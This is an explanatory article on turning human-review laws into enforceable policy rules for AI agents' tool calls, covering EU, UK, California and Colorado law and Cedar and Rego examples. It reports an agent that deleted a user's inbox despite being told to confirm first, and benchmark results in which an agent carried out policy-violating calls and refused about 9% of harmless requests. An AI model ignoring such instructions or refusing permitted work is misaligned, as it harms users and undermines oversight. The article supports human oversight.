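# Translating human-review laws and other legal duties into machine-checkable rules for AI agents

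## What does it mean to turn a legal duty into a rule a machine can check?

A human-review mandate is a legal duty to have a person make, check, reconsider or be able to override a decision. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton remind their clients that a company keeps its legal duties when it hands work to AI agents. One way to meet such a duty in software is to write it as a policy rule, a machine-checkable statement of which actions an agent may take, which it may not take, and which must wait for a person's approval. Translating legal language into such a rule involves legal, technical and organisational choices, and usually loses part of the meaning.

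### Agents, tool calls and the enforcement point

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software tools, often over many steps. A language model chooses the steps as the work proceeds rather than following a script, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can take different routes, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. Each request to a tool is a tool call, which consists of a function's name and its arguments, such as `reject_candidate(4417)`. An agent in a personnel department, asked to deal with staff who failed their probation, might search the employee database, draft letters and then call `terminate_employment` once for each name.

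According to *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an AWS post about its own product, a language model cannot affect the outside world directly. It only produces text, which a separate program, the orchestrator, reads to invoke tools. A company can put an enforcement point between the model and the tools, where software checks each tool call against the rules before it runs. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls this boundary the only place where enforcement is possible. In AWS's product, a gateway at this boundary blocks all calls by default and allows only those that the written policies permit. The glossary entry *PEP* from NIST, the US standards institute, separates the enforcement point, which carries out a decision, from the "policy decision point", which makes it. AWS's guarantee covers only calls that pass through the gateway, and the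 same limit applies to any rule enforced there.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes a software environment for running agents, defines the check as a function of four inputs (the tool, its arguments, the current state of the system and the active policy) with three possible results, ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. Other products use different names for these results, which mean allow, hold for approval, and block. A policy rule that leads to a hold is an approval rule. In the system that *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) presents, software scans the code an agent has just written and pauses if it finds a listed tool. It resumes after explicit approval, or after automatic approval if someone has configured that. Automatic approval would defeat the purpose of a human-review mandate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted some form of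 runtime approval in 15 production systems, so the mechanism is now common. It is harder to decide what to hold and what an approval must consist of.

### The parts of a legal duty

Legislative drafters break a duty into parts using a method that George Coode worked out in the nineteenth century. A Commonwealth drafting manual still teaches it in the chapter *The Basic Elements of a Legislative Sentence*. A legal sentence has a legal subject (the person the rule affects), a legal action (what that person must, may or must not do) and usually a context (the circumstances in which the rule operates). Exceptions are part of the context and tend to begin with "unless". One of the manual's examples forbids people from entering or leaving a declared infected area unless the District Veterinary Officer has authorised them. A programmer could code this rule almost as written, provided that someone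 keeps a list of infected areas and a record of authorisations.

The manual's sentence about cattle is harder: "Cattle must be confined or tethered in an infected area." The verb is passive, and the sentence doesn't name who has the duty. It could be the owner, the farmer or the lorry driver, and a programmer given such a sentence has to decide.

Rules for software also need a deadline and a form of proof, which Coode's scheme does not list separately. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, rewrites every duty as seven entries: the acting party, the action, the resource involved, the condition, the decision (such as allow, deny or escalate), the evidence to be kept, and the accountable owner. Koch's acting party is often not Coode's legal subject. For example, employment law binds the employer, but the acting party in the rule is an agent, which has no legal duties.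 The "owner" entry links the rule to someone in the company.

To translate a human-review mandate, a translator has to establish whom the duty binds, what act it regulates, on what condition, with what exceptions, by when and with what proof. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who work through apps such as Uber, supplies most of this. Platforms must leave any decision to terminate a worker's account to a human, and must answer a worker's request for review in writing within two weeks, with an exception for workers who are also "business users" under another EU regulation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these duties into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count from the news site EUobserver cited in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók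 védelmét* (2026). In most other member states, platforms do not yet have a complete national text to translate.

### One sentence of advice and a three-line rule

An engineer is more likely to receive a sentence of advice than a statute. Suppose counsel writes, "A person must review every dismissal." Of the elements listed above, this sentence includes an act and a requirement but no exceptions, deadline or proof, and "a person" could be anyone. If the advice is based on the directive, it also departs from it, because the directive requires a human being to make the decision, and reviewing a decision made by software may well fall short of that.

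Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a compact form for rules about agents, built from a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In their example an agent is about to transfer money; if the recipient is not a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. Counsel's sentence fits the same mould:

```
trigger   terminate_employment(employee_id)
check     no stored approval for employee_id
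enforce   hold until a member of "HR reviewers" approves
```

The first line names the tool call that triggers the rule. The second is a predicate, a condition that software can evaluate as true or false from recorded facts. The third gives the outcome. When a member of the group approves, the system stores the approval, the predicate becomes false and the call goes through.

| Counsel's word | Counterpart in the rule | Left without a counterpart |
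|---|---|---|
| "dismissal" | The tool `terminate_employment` | Ending someone's work by other means, such as cutting all their shifts |
| "every" | The check runs on each call to that tool | Dismissals that a manager carries out in another system or on paper |
| "a person" | An account in the group "HR reviewers" | Whether the holder of the account has the training and standing to refuse |
| "must" | The hold | The employer's own duty, since the rule restrains only the agent |
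| "review" | A stored approval | Reading the file and forming a view of the case |

The word "review" loses the most meaning in translation. The rule can show that an authorised account pressed a button before the dismissal took effect, which is useful, but it cannot show that anybody considered the case.

Less obviously, the predicate checks for an approval attached to the employee, whereas counsel's "every" referred to dismissals. If HR approves a dismissal in March, the manager withdraws it, and the agent tries to dismiss the same employee in September, the old approval is still on file and the call passes without review. Tying the approval to a case number would fix this.

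It also matters who approves an action. *AgentSpec* requires approval from the agent's user, which makes sense for a bank transfer. But in a dismissal, the user may be the manager who wanted to dismiss the employee.

A predicate also depends on where its facts come from. AWS distinguishes between facts in a signed identity token, which the model cannot alter, and arguments that the model writes into the tool call. If the company narrowed the rule to dismissals for misconduct and let the agent fill in the reason, the agent's wording would determine whether a person reviewed the case.

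### Who takes part, and what each of them knows

A lawyer or an engineer working alone would probably miss the stale March approval. The lawyer knows that dismissal in law covers more than any one button in the personnel system, but probably does not know how that system stores approvals. The engineer knows how approvals are stored and which tools can end an employee's access or pay, but has little reason to suspect that using one of them amounts to a dismissal in law. A compliance officer knows what an auditor or regulator will later ask to see. The reviewer knows how many cases arrive on a Friday afternoon and what the approval screen leaves out, but is perhaps the person the others are least likely to consult.

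Research on law and software describes the same gaps more generally. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026) reports that lawyers may not understand what AI systems can do and that the two fields use terms differently. For example, lawyers use "exception" for a case that a duty does not reach, while programmers use it for an error that interrupts a program. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) reports that software practitioners often struggle to derive precise, verifiable requirements from legal texts. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), drawing on earlier work, describes the resulting errors as systematic. Systematic errors will turn up again in the next rule that the same team writes.

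The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes who should govern agents inside a company, and it assigns product teams to "interpret and implement" the decision-makers' directives. The engineer who chose `terminate_employment` as the trigger was interpreting, because that choice determined what counts as a dismissal. No lawyer will have looked at the choice unless the team sends it back to counsel.

### Stated control, operating control and evidence

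Auditors have long had terms for the gap between a written requirement and what happens in practice, and an article on the legal news site Mondaq applies them to AI. It starts with a line that many company policies contain in some form, which says that AI outputs "shall be subject to human review". That line is a stated control. The operating control is the mechanism that carries it out, which for human review includes the reviewer's time, information and real freedom to say no. Evidence is the record showing that the mechanism worked in a particular case. A company can have any one of these without the others. Counsel's sentence in the staff handbook is a stated control. The three-line rule and the reviewer together make up the operating control. The stored approval is evidence, but weak evidence if it holds only a name and a time.

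The PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, draws similar distinctions for financial controls in *AS 2201*. An auditor tests a control's design by checking whether it would work if people with the necessary authority and competence ran it as prescribed. The auditor separately tests its operation by checking whether it runs as designed and whether the people running it have that authority and competence. Asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control is effective. Observation gives better evidence, inspecting documents gives better evidence still, and performing the control again gives the best. For an approval rule, an auditor can easily repeat the software's part by sending a test call and seeing whether the system holds it, but repeating the reviewer's judgment takes a second reviewer and the full file.

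The analogy has a limit. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective even if it sometimes fails, because the aim is reasonable assurance about the accounts as a whole. But counsel's sentence covers every dismissal, so handling 99 cases correctly does little for the employee whose case was missed.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The quickest way to give an agent a rule, such as "Never dismiss anyone without approval," is to write it into the prompt, the text the model receives with its task. Auditors would call this a stated control. Kaptein and colleagues grant that such instructions make violations less likely, but the prompt doesn't block the action if the model proposes it anyway. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls these instructions "Pretty Please" requests and advises against relying on them wherever a rule is concrete and a hard mechanism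 exists to enforce it. It accepts softer methods for vague aims, such as discouraging flattery.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety research director at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was too large. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects". Agents condense their earlier context when it grows too long, and an instruction can be lost in the process. A rule at an enforcement point is outside the model's context, so compaction cannot remove it.

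*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 with requests designed to draw it into breaking a company policy. Every violation used a tool that the agent was allowed to use, so the breach lay in an argument, a resource or a missing condition, as in the dismissal example. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a violating call in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy, the rate fell to between 13% and 15%, a large improvement but still far too high for a duty that covers every case. The same agent also refused about 9% of harmless requests.

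A check outside the agent can still fail. Shang and colleagues trained a separate model to judge each proposed call, and it let a violation through in about 8% of the hostile episodes. A fixed rule gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts. Shang and colleagues accept that such rules can enforce a policy directly if somebody has encoded it fully and the facts are available before the call runs. Most of the difficulty with human-review mandates is in meeting those two conditions.

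### Over-blocking and under-blocking

A translated rule over-blocks when it stops or holds an action that the law permits. It under-blocks when it allows an action that the law forbids, including one that needed a person's review and did not get it. The dismissal rule can do both. If the personnel system also uses `terminate_employment` to record resignations, the rule holds every resignation for a review that counsel never asked for. But the rule does not check the call when the agent uses the scheduling tool to remove a courier from all future shifts.

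Reducing missed violations often means blocking more harmless actions. Shang and colleagues tested ready-made guard models on scenarios similar to the training data. PolicyGuard-4B missed violations in 32.5% of hostile episodes and blocked something in only 2.8% of harmless ones, while Phi-4 missed violations in 15.0% and blocked something in 28.4%. These guards are language models making judgments, but someone writing a fixed rule faces a similar choice when deciding how many tools should trigger it.

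Some under-blocking occurs because the relevant facts are not recorded, however broadly the author draws the rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines breaches that depend on facts missing from everything the agent handles, such as a hidden restriction on who may receive a document. Similarly, a predicate cannot test whether a courier's "pause" is in fact permanent unless some system records that.

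When an approval rule over-blocks, each unnecessary hold takes someone only a few minutes, but the minutes add up. AWS warns of approval fatigue, and Kaptein and colleagues note that a fleet of agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review. A reviewer who clears forty resignations before lunch may give the one contested dismissal among them the same two seconds, and it will be logged as approved. Over-blocking is also easier to notice than under-blocking, because staff complain when the system holds up their work. A dismissal that went through the scheduling tool leaves no entry in the approval log, so to find it someone has to compare that log with the payroll or another record of who actually stopped working.

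## What do laws that require human review actually demand?

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for at least four legal duties. Some laws require a person to take part before a decision takes effect. Others require a person to reconsider a decision if the affected individual asks. The EU's AI Act requires that people can watch a system, override it and stop it, and for one use of biometric identification it also requires two people to confirm a match separately. The rule that holds `terminate_employment` until HR approves suits the first duty but does little for the others. Several laws contain more than one of these duties, and which one applies can depend on how the company arranges its process.

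### Taking part before the decision takes effect

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, sets a strict human-review requirement for health insurance. An AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may decide whether a treatment is necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Because competence depends on the case, an insurer's approval rule has to compare the reviewer's speciality with the treatment, not just check that the reviewer's account is in a "clinicians" group.

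The statute also raises legal problems for an obvious design, in which the agent approves straightforward requests at once and holds the rest for a doctor. If the agent sorts requests by how necessary the treatment looks, some patients wait because of that assessment, which is arguably a "delay". The instant approvals may also violate the statute, which reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician. Counsel has to settle both points before anyone writes a trigger. Colorado has its own law on AI in health-insurance coverage decisions, HB 26-1139, which the National Law Review lists as effective from 1 January 2027.

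Most laws on automated decisions are less absolute. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators and the EU's Court of Justice read this as a ban that applies even if no one invokes the right. A company can avoid the ban by involving a person in the decision. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract with the individual, authorised by law, or made with the individual's explicit consent.

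Article 22 does not define how much human involvement is enough. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. It can also be unclear which step is the decision, because the Court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

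In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of cases in which software alone may decide. The contract exception would also apply even where a person could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act. The existing wording applies until the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its restriction on solely automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, allow software alone to make most significant decisions if the company offers certain safeguards, including human intervention on request. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human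 involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

For a UK employer, the rule an agent needs can depend on the data it uses. If an agent selects staff for dismissal partly from their sickness records, a person will usually need to review the decision before it takes effect. Data protection law does not require this prior review if the agent uses only sales figures, though unfair dismissal law still applies. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, issued guidance on the new articles in 2026. A team that uses tests from this guidance should record which version it used and whether that version was a consultation draft, because a draft's wording can change.

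California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, use human involvement to mark where the rules begin. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the regulations reach only businesses covered by the state's privacy act: those with more than about $28 million in annual revenue, those that process the data of 100,000 or more consumers or households, and those that earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A tool is ADMT only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) sets out the three parts of that term. A human reviewer must:

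- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have "the authority to make or change the decision" on the basis of that analysis.

If one part is missing, the tool becomes ADMT. The decision is not unlawful for that reason alone, but the company must give people a notice before it uses the tool, an explanation on request and, in most cases, a way to opt out or appeal. A company that relied on its approval rule to stay outside the regulations may have prepared none of these. An engineer who sees the approval button as one of several safeguards is unlikely to know that it alone was meant to keep the company outside the regulations.

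California employers will also have to translate SB 947, which covers automated systems in discipline and dismissal and applies from 1 July 2027. An employer that satisfies the three-part test for a dismissal will have to check the process again against that statute.

### Reconsidering a decision on request

Colorado gives much less weight to whether a person checks the output first. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the state's SB 26-189 has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews. Its duties apply whenever a tool's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, a phrase that has its own definition and rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a hiring manager who receives several hundred applications, has an AI tool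 rank them and mostly interviews the top-ranked applicants. The law may well apply even though the manager makes the final choice.

The Act covers decisions on education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. Someone who is refused, dismissed or offered materially worse terms may ask for human review after the decision is made. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions about people, must then provide "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

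The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines meaningful human review in more detail than the European laws do. The deployer must designate an individual who has authority "to approve, modify, or override a consequential decision". That individual also:

- considers "relevant, available primary evidence";
- has training to conduct the review;
- "does not default to the system output";
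- has access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

The last item does not entitle the reviewer to source code, model weights or other trade secrets. Some of the information has to come from the tool's developer, who must give the deployer instructions for meaningful human review where it applies.

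California and Colorado both require the reviewer to have authority and some understanding of the output. Colorado also requires training and consideration of primary evidence, such as the job application rather than its score, and its definition is explicitly meant to prevent reviewers from accepting the system's output by default. Software can check designation, authority and training against a company's records before a reviewer receives a case. It is harder to test whether the reviewer considered the evidence or defaulted to the output, because that depends on what they did during the review, and the statute sets no measure for it, such as a minimum time or a rate of reversals.

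The word "modify" also affects the design of the approval screen. If the screen has only Approve and Reject buttons, a reviewer can stop a dismissal but can't replace it with a written warning. For the reviewer to be able to modify a decision in practice, the software has to let them edit the held call or substitute another one.

An interim draft of Colorado's rules, from October 2026, gave more detail about who may review a decision. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the draft allowed outside reviewers if the contract kept the deployer from influencing individual outcomes. It protected reviewers from steering and retaliation, and required them to consider the person's individual circumstances. It also barred ADMT from performing the review, but allowed other tools to summarise, translate or route information for the reviewer. Under that wording, an agent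 could assemble the file, but if it also recommended upholding the decision, it would be hard to describe as a tool that only presents information.

The state's Department of Law adopted final rules on 19 November 2026. They include factors for deciding when review is commercially reasonable. The National Law Review (2026) reports that a company that declines review as commercially unreasonable must support its position with specific evidence. The rules become final 20 days after publication.

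The Act's duties start on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may not be able to enforce them then. The governor signed the Act on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), which also gives the start date. The AI company xAI has since challenged the Act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file a motion asking the court to block the Act. Counted from 19 November, that gives it until 17 December. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion, though xAI may decide not to file one. The order does not delay the duties themselves, but it matters a good deal in practice because the Act gives individuals no new right to sue.

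Enforcement may also be lenient at first. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes a letter in which the department undertook to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but objects that this statement does not bind the department later. Until 2030 the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to cure a violation where a cure is possible, unless the company violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. That exception is a risk for anyone who writes rules for software, because a badly translated rule makes the same mistake in every case it handles. The Chamber asked for clarification that "repeatedly" means "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance", but a faulty rule could qualify even on that reading.

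Other laws give people a similar right when software decides alone. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires these safeguards for significant decisions made by software alone, and also requires that people be told about those decisions. In California, a business that uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a significant decision must generally let people opt out. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the business can instead let them appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

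Holding the agent's original call does not satisfy any of these rights. The decision has usually taken effect, and the trigger is a message from the person affected. It may arrive by post or telephone and never pass through the enforcement point. Somebody has to record it as a case, and a rule can then prevent an agent from disposing of that case alone:

```
trigger   close_review(case_id)
check     no outcome for case_id from a designated, trained reviewer
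enforce   block
```

This rule needs a timer and a named person who is alerted when it runs out, because the rule does not make anyone carry out the review. If a request sits unopened in a shared inbox, the company can breach its duty without the agent making any tool calls.

The October draft contained one related duty that a check on tool calls could enforce. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that employers would have had to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected inaccurate data. As soon as somebody logged a correction request, an agent would have to hold every further call that would carry out the decision, such as one to stop pay or close an email account.

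### Watching, overriding and stopping the system

The EU's AI Act sets human oversight requirements for both the design and the staffing of high-risk AI systems. High-risk uses include recruitment, promotion and dismissal. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

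Article 26 places a matching duty on the deployer, who must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. An employer that puts a trainee in charge of the stop button breaches this duty, even if the provider met its own.

Except for biometric identification, neither article requires anyone to review a particular decision before it takes effect. An employer could let an agent reject a thousand applicants in an afternoon and might still comply with Article 14, as long as competent people could notice a problem and intervene. The GDPR would apply separately to each rejection. A rule that holds every rejection for human approval would not by itself satisfy Article 14, because a person who sees one case at a time may be unable to see how the system behaves across all cases or to stop it.

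The stop function needs a rule that covers every tool:

```
trigger   any tool call by the agent
check     the stop switch is on
enforce   block
```

The rule is simple to write, and it works whatever the model tries to do next. Article 14 also requires the system to come to a halt "in a safe state", which is harder. Suppose the agent has cancelled an employee's building pass and removed the payroll record, but has not yet sent the letter. Blocking the next call would leave the employee locked out, unpaid and uninformed. The team has to decide in advance which sequences the agent may finish after a stop and which ones a person should undo. Reversing an output also requires a tool that can do it, so a policy rule cannot cleanly reinstate an employee if the personnel system has no way to do so.

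These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Two people confirming separately

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, for example software that compares faces on a camera feed with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The duty also starts on the postponed date of 2 December 2027.

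The Act's preamble softens the burden a little. One of the two people may be the operator of the system, they may work for different organisations, and it may be enough for the system to record both verifications automatically in its logs. For a venue whose agent can turn visitors away or alert guards, the rule might read:

```
trigger   refuse_entry(match_id) or alert_security(match_id)
check     fewer than two qualified people have confirmed match_id
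enforce   hold
```

The confirmations apply to the match, so a match that two people have confirmed can support both actions. The approval in the dismissal rule, however, is supposed to cover only one dismissal. The check also has to count people rather than stored approvals or accounts. Otherwise, one guard could satisfy it by pressing the button twice or by using an administrator's login as well as their own. The Act doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. Hiding it until both have responded follows the cautious reading of "separately" and has little downside.

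### The same dismissal in different places

Suppose a retailer's agent proposes to dismiss a warehouse worker for missing productivity targets. If the worker is in Germany, the GDPR will normally require a person to take a real part in the decision, because the employer would struggle to show that a fully automated decision was necessary for the employment contract. The hold-and-approve rule fits this case, provided the reviewer is competent and free to refuse. From December 2027, the employer will also need people who can oversee the agent as a whole and stop it.

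If the worker is in Manchester and the agent used no special category data, the UK GDPR permits the dismissal without prior human involvement, but the worker can demand human intervention afterwards. In Los Angeles, a company covered by the regulations can choose between real human involvement before the dismissal and the duties that apply to using automated decision-making technology (ADMT). From July 2027, it must also comply with SB 947.

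In Denver, the employer may hold the agent's call for approval. Even if an HR officer approved the dismissal, the worker can still ask for meaningful human review if the agent's recommendation materially influenced it. The statutory definition does not require a different reviewer, but an officer who has already signed the dismissal would have more trouble showing that they did not default to the system's output. Applying the approval rule in every country therefore does not give a retailer a way to respond to the worker in Denver or the one in Manchester.

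| Law | What a person must do | Trigger | Reviewer's qualities | Timing and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Make the decision | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | Licensed clinician competent in the specific clinical issues | Before the decision; in force since 1 January 2025 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Take part in the decision, or intervene on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Authority and competence to change the decision, according to the 2018 guidelines | Before, or after a request; in force, with an amendment proposed in 2025 |
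| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Intervene on request; usually take part beforehand if the decision uses special category data | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No statutory list | Usually after a request; in force since 5 February 2026 |
| California ADMT regulations | Take part, which keeps the tool outside the rules, or hear an appeal as an alternative to an opt-out | Significant decision about a consumer, including employees | Can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, can change the decision | Before, or on appeal; compliance by 1 January 2027 |
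| Colorado SB 26-189 | Reconsider on request, where commercially reasonable | Adverse outcome that a tool materially influenced | Designated, trained, able to approve, modify or override; considers primary evidence; does not default to the output | After a request; duties from 1 January 2027, enforcement restricted by court order |
| EU AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Be able to watch, override and stop the system | Use of a high-risk system | Competence, training, authority and support | Throughout use; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
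| EU AI Act Article 14(5) | Confirm separately, by at least two people | Acting on a remote biometric match | Competence, training and authority | Before any action on the match; from 2 December 2027 |

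## What can a rule about an agent's tool calls express?

Even the conditions in these laws that look simple enough for software to test require different facts from one another, and some require facts that no single tool call contains. The laws contain many conditions that look this simple, including that a clinician approved a denial, that two people confirmed a match, and that a dismissal used no health data.

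### How a check produces a verdict

When an agent makes a tool call, the enforcement point pauses the call and collects the facts that the rules refer to. The function name and arguments come from the call, while other facts, such as the user's identity or a stored approval, come from the company's records. A policy engine then evaluates the rules against these facts and returns a verdict.

Cedar, the open-source policy language that AWS's gateway uses, sorts the facts into four inputs. As Cedar's documentation explains, the principal is whoever is acting, the action is what they want to do, the resource is the thing they want to do it to, and the context holds other details of the request. In Cedar the dismissal rule might read:

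```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"terminate_employment",
  resource
)
when { context.approved };
```

The rule sets no condition on the principal or the resource, so it covers any agent and any employee. The field `approved` is true if the enforcement point has found a valid approval for this dismissal. The same rule in Rego, the language of an open-source engine called Open Policy Agent, looks like this:

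```
package agent.tools

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool == "terminate_employment"
  input.approved
}
```

Both versions release a dismissal only if `approved` is true. Cedar denies every request that no `permit` rule covers, so the author doesn't have to write a default. Rego needs the `default` line. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that without it, a rule whose conditions fail is undefined, and the programmer of the enforcement point has to decide how to handle that result.

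Cedar returns only Allow or Deny, so the surrounding software has to turn some denials into holds. Cedar's response lists any `forbid` rules that caused a denial, but the list is empty if the request failed only because nothing permitted it. So with the rule above, a dismissal that needs approval gets the same response as a call to a tool the agent should never use. A Rego rule, by contrast, can have any value, including "hold".

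The two languages also handle conflicts between rules differently. In Cedar, any `forbid` rule that matches a request overrides every `permit` rule, so a compliance team can add a prohibition without reading what other teams have permitted. In Rego, several `allow` rules act as alternatives, so one careless addition can allow calls that none of the other rules would.

Rego has no built-in way to choose between rules that give the same result different values. For example, one rule might set `verdict` to "hold" for dismissals while another sets it to "allow" for calls from the HR department's own agent. When that agent tries to dismiss someone, the engine reports an error and gives no verdict. Open Policy Agent's *eval_conflict_error* warns that a policy with this flaw can work for months or years before a case meets both conditions. Policy writers can prevent the conflict by making the conditions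 mutually exclusive, and the enforcement point should block the call if it receives an error.

The enforcement point must set `approved` itself. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, rules in AWS's gateway also read the tool's parameters through the context. An agent that could supply `approved` as a parameter could therefore approve its own dismissals.

### When a fact is missing

If the approvals database is down and the enforcement point sends the request without `approved`, both rules above block the dismissal. Cedar cannot evaluate the condition, so it skips the rule, and nothing else permits the call. In Rego, `allow` defaults to false.

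An engineer could also write the duty as a prohibition, which may look closer to counsel's wording:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"terminate_employment",
  resource
)
unless { context.approved };
```

A separate rule might permit the agent to use all the personnel tools. In that case, the prohibition blocks the dismissal if `approved` is false. But if `approved` is missing, evaluating the prohibition causes an error, so Cedar skips it and the general permission lets the dismissal through. Cedar also skips a permission that refers to a missing fact, but skipping a permission blocks the call.

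Cedar's designers chose to skip faulty rules because they thought the alternative was worse. An application with 100 working policies could start refusing every request when someone adds a faulty 101st. In the source code of Cedar 4.11.0, skipping is the only mode. Cedar's response still lists errors, so the enforcement point can block any call that produces one. The rule's author can also fix the rule by writing `unless { context has approved && context.approved }`, which checks that the field exists before reading it.

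Cedar's validator catches a missing check of this kind, but only if the schema, the company's description of its data, marks `approved` as optional. The validator's guarantee covers only requests that match the schema, and a request sent during a database failure may not match it.

Rego has a similar problem with missing data. A rule that denies a dismissal if `input.approved == false` does nothing when the field is missing, because the comparison is undefined. Writing `not input.approved` covers both false and missing values. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* explains that negation can still fail in longer expressions. For example, a rule might deny a dismissal if `not trained(reviewer_of(input.case_id))`. If nobody has assigned a reviewer, the inner lookup finds nothing, and under Rego's older behaviour the whole rule fails, so it doesn't deny the dismissal. Adding `import future.keywords.not`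 to the policy corrects this.

Rules about data need the same care when a fact hasn't been recorded. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) treats a condition about something not yet recorded as false, so a casualty record without a location never counts as outside its permitted area. Under that convention, a rule that holds a dismissal "if the file contains health data" releases the dismissal whenever nobody has labelled the file. It is safer to release a dismissal only if someone has recorded that the file contains no health data, though this rule will hold many more dismissals until the company has labelled its files.

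### Four classes of rule

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) sorts policies into four classes by the information needed to check them.

An action-local policy depends only on the current call. For example, to comply with California's SB 1120, an insurer could block every call an agent makes to `deny_treatment`, which requires checking only the tool's name.

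A relational history-dependent policy compares the call with earlier events. The dismissal rule belongs here, because the approval has to come before the call and concern the same dismissal. In the temporal logic that the study uses, it would read:

```
□ ∀d. ( dismiss(d) → ♦ approved(d) )
```

The formula means that at every moment (□), for every dismissal d (∀d), if the agent carries out d, somebody has approved d at or before that moment (♦). In Cedar or Rego, the enforcement point has to look up this history and supply it as a fact, as it does with `approved`.

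A metric history-dependent policy adds a time limit, such as requiring the approval to be less than 24 hours old. In one of the study's test logs, the monitor passed an export 12 hours after consent, flagged one 48 hours after consent, and passed another after consent was renewed. Another rule flagged a device switch if it was the third within six hours. A company could adapt this rule to pause the queue of a reviewer who has approved thirty dismissals in an hour.

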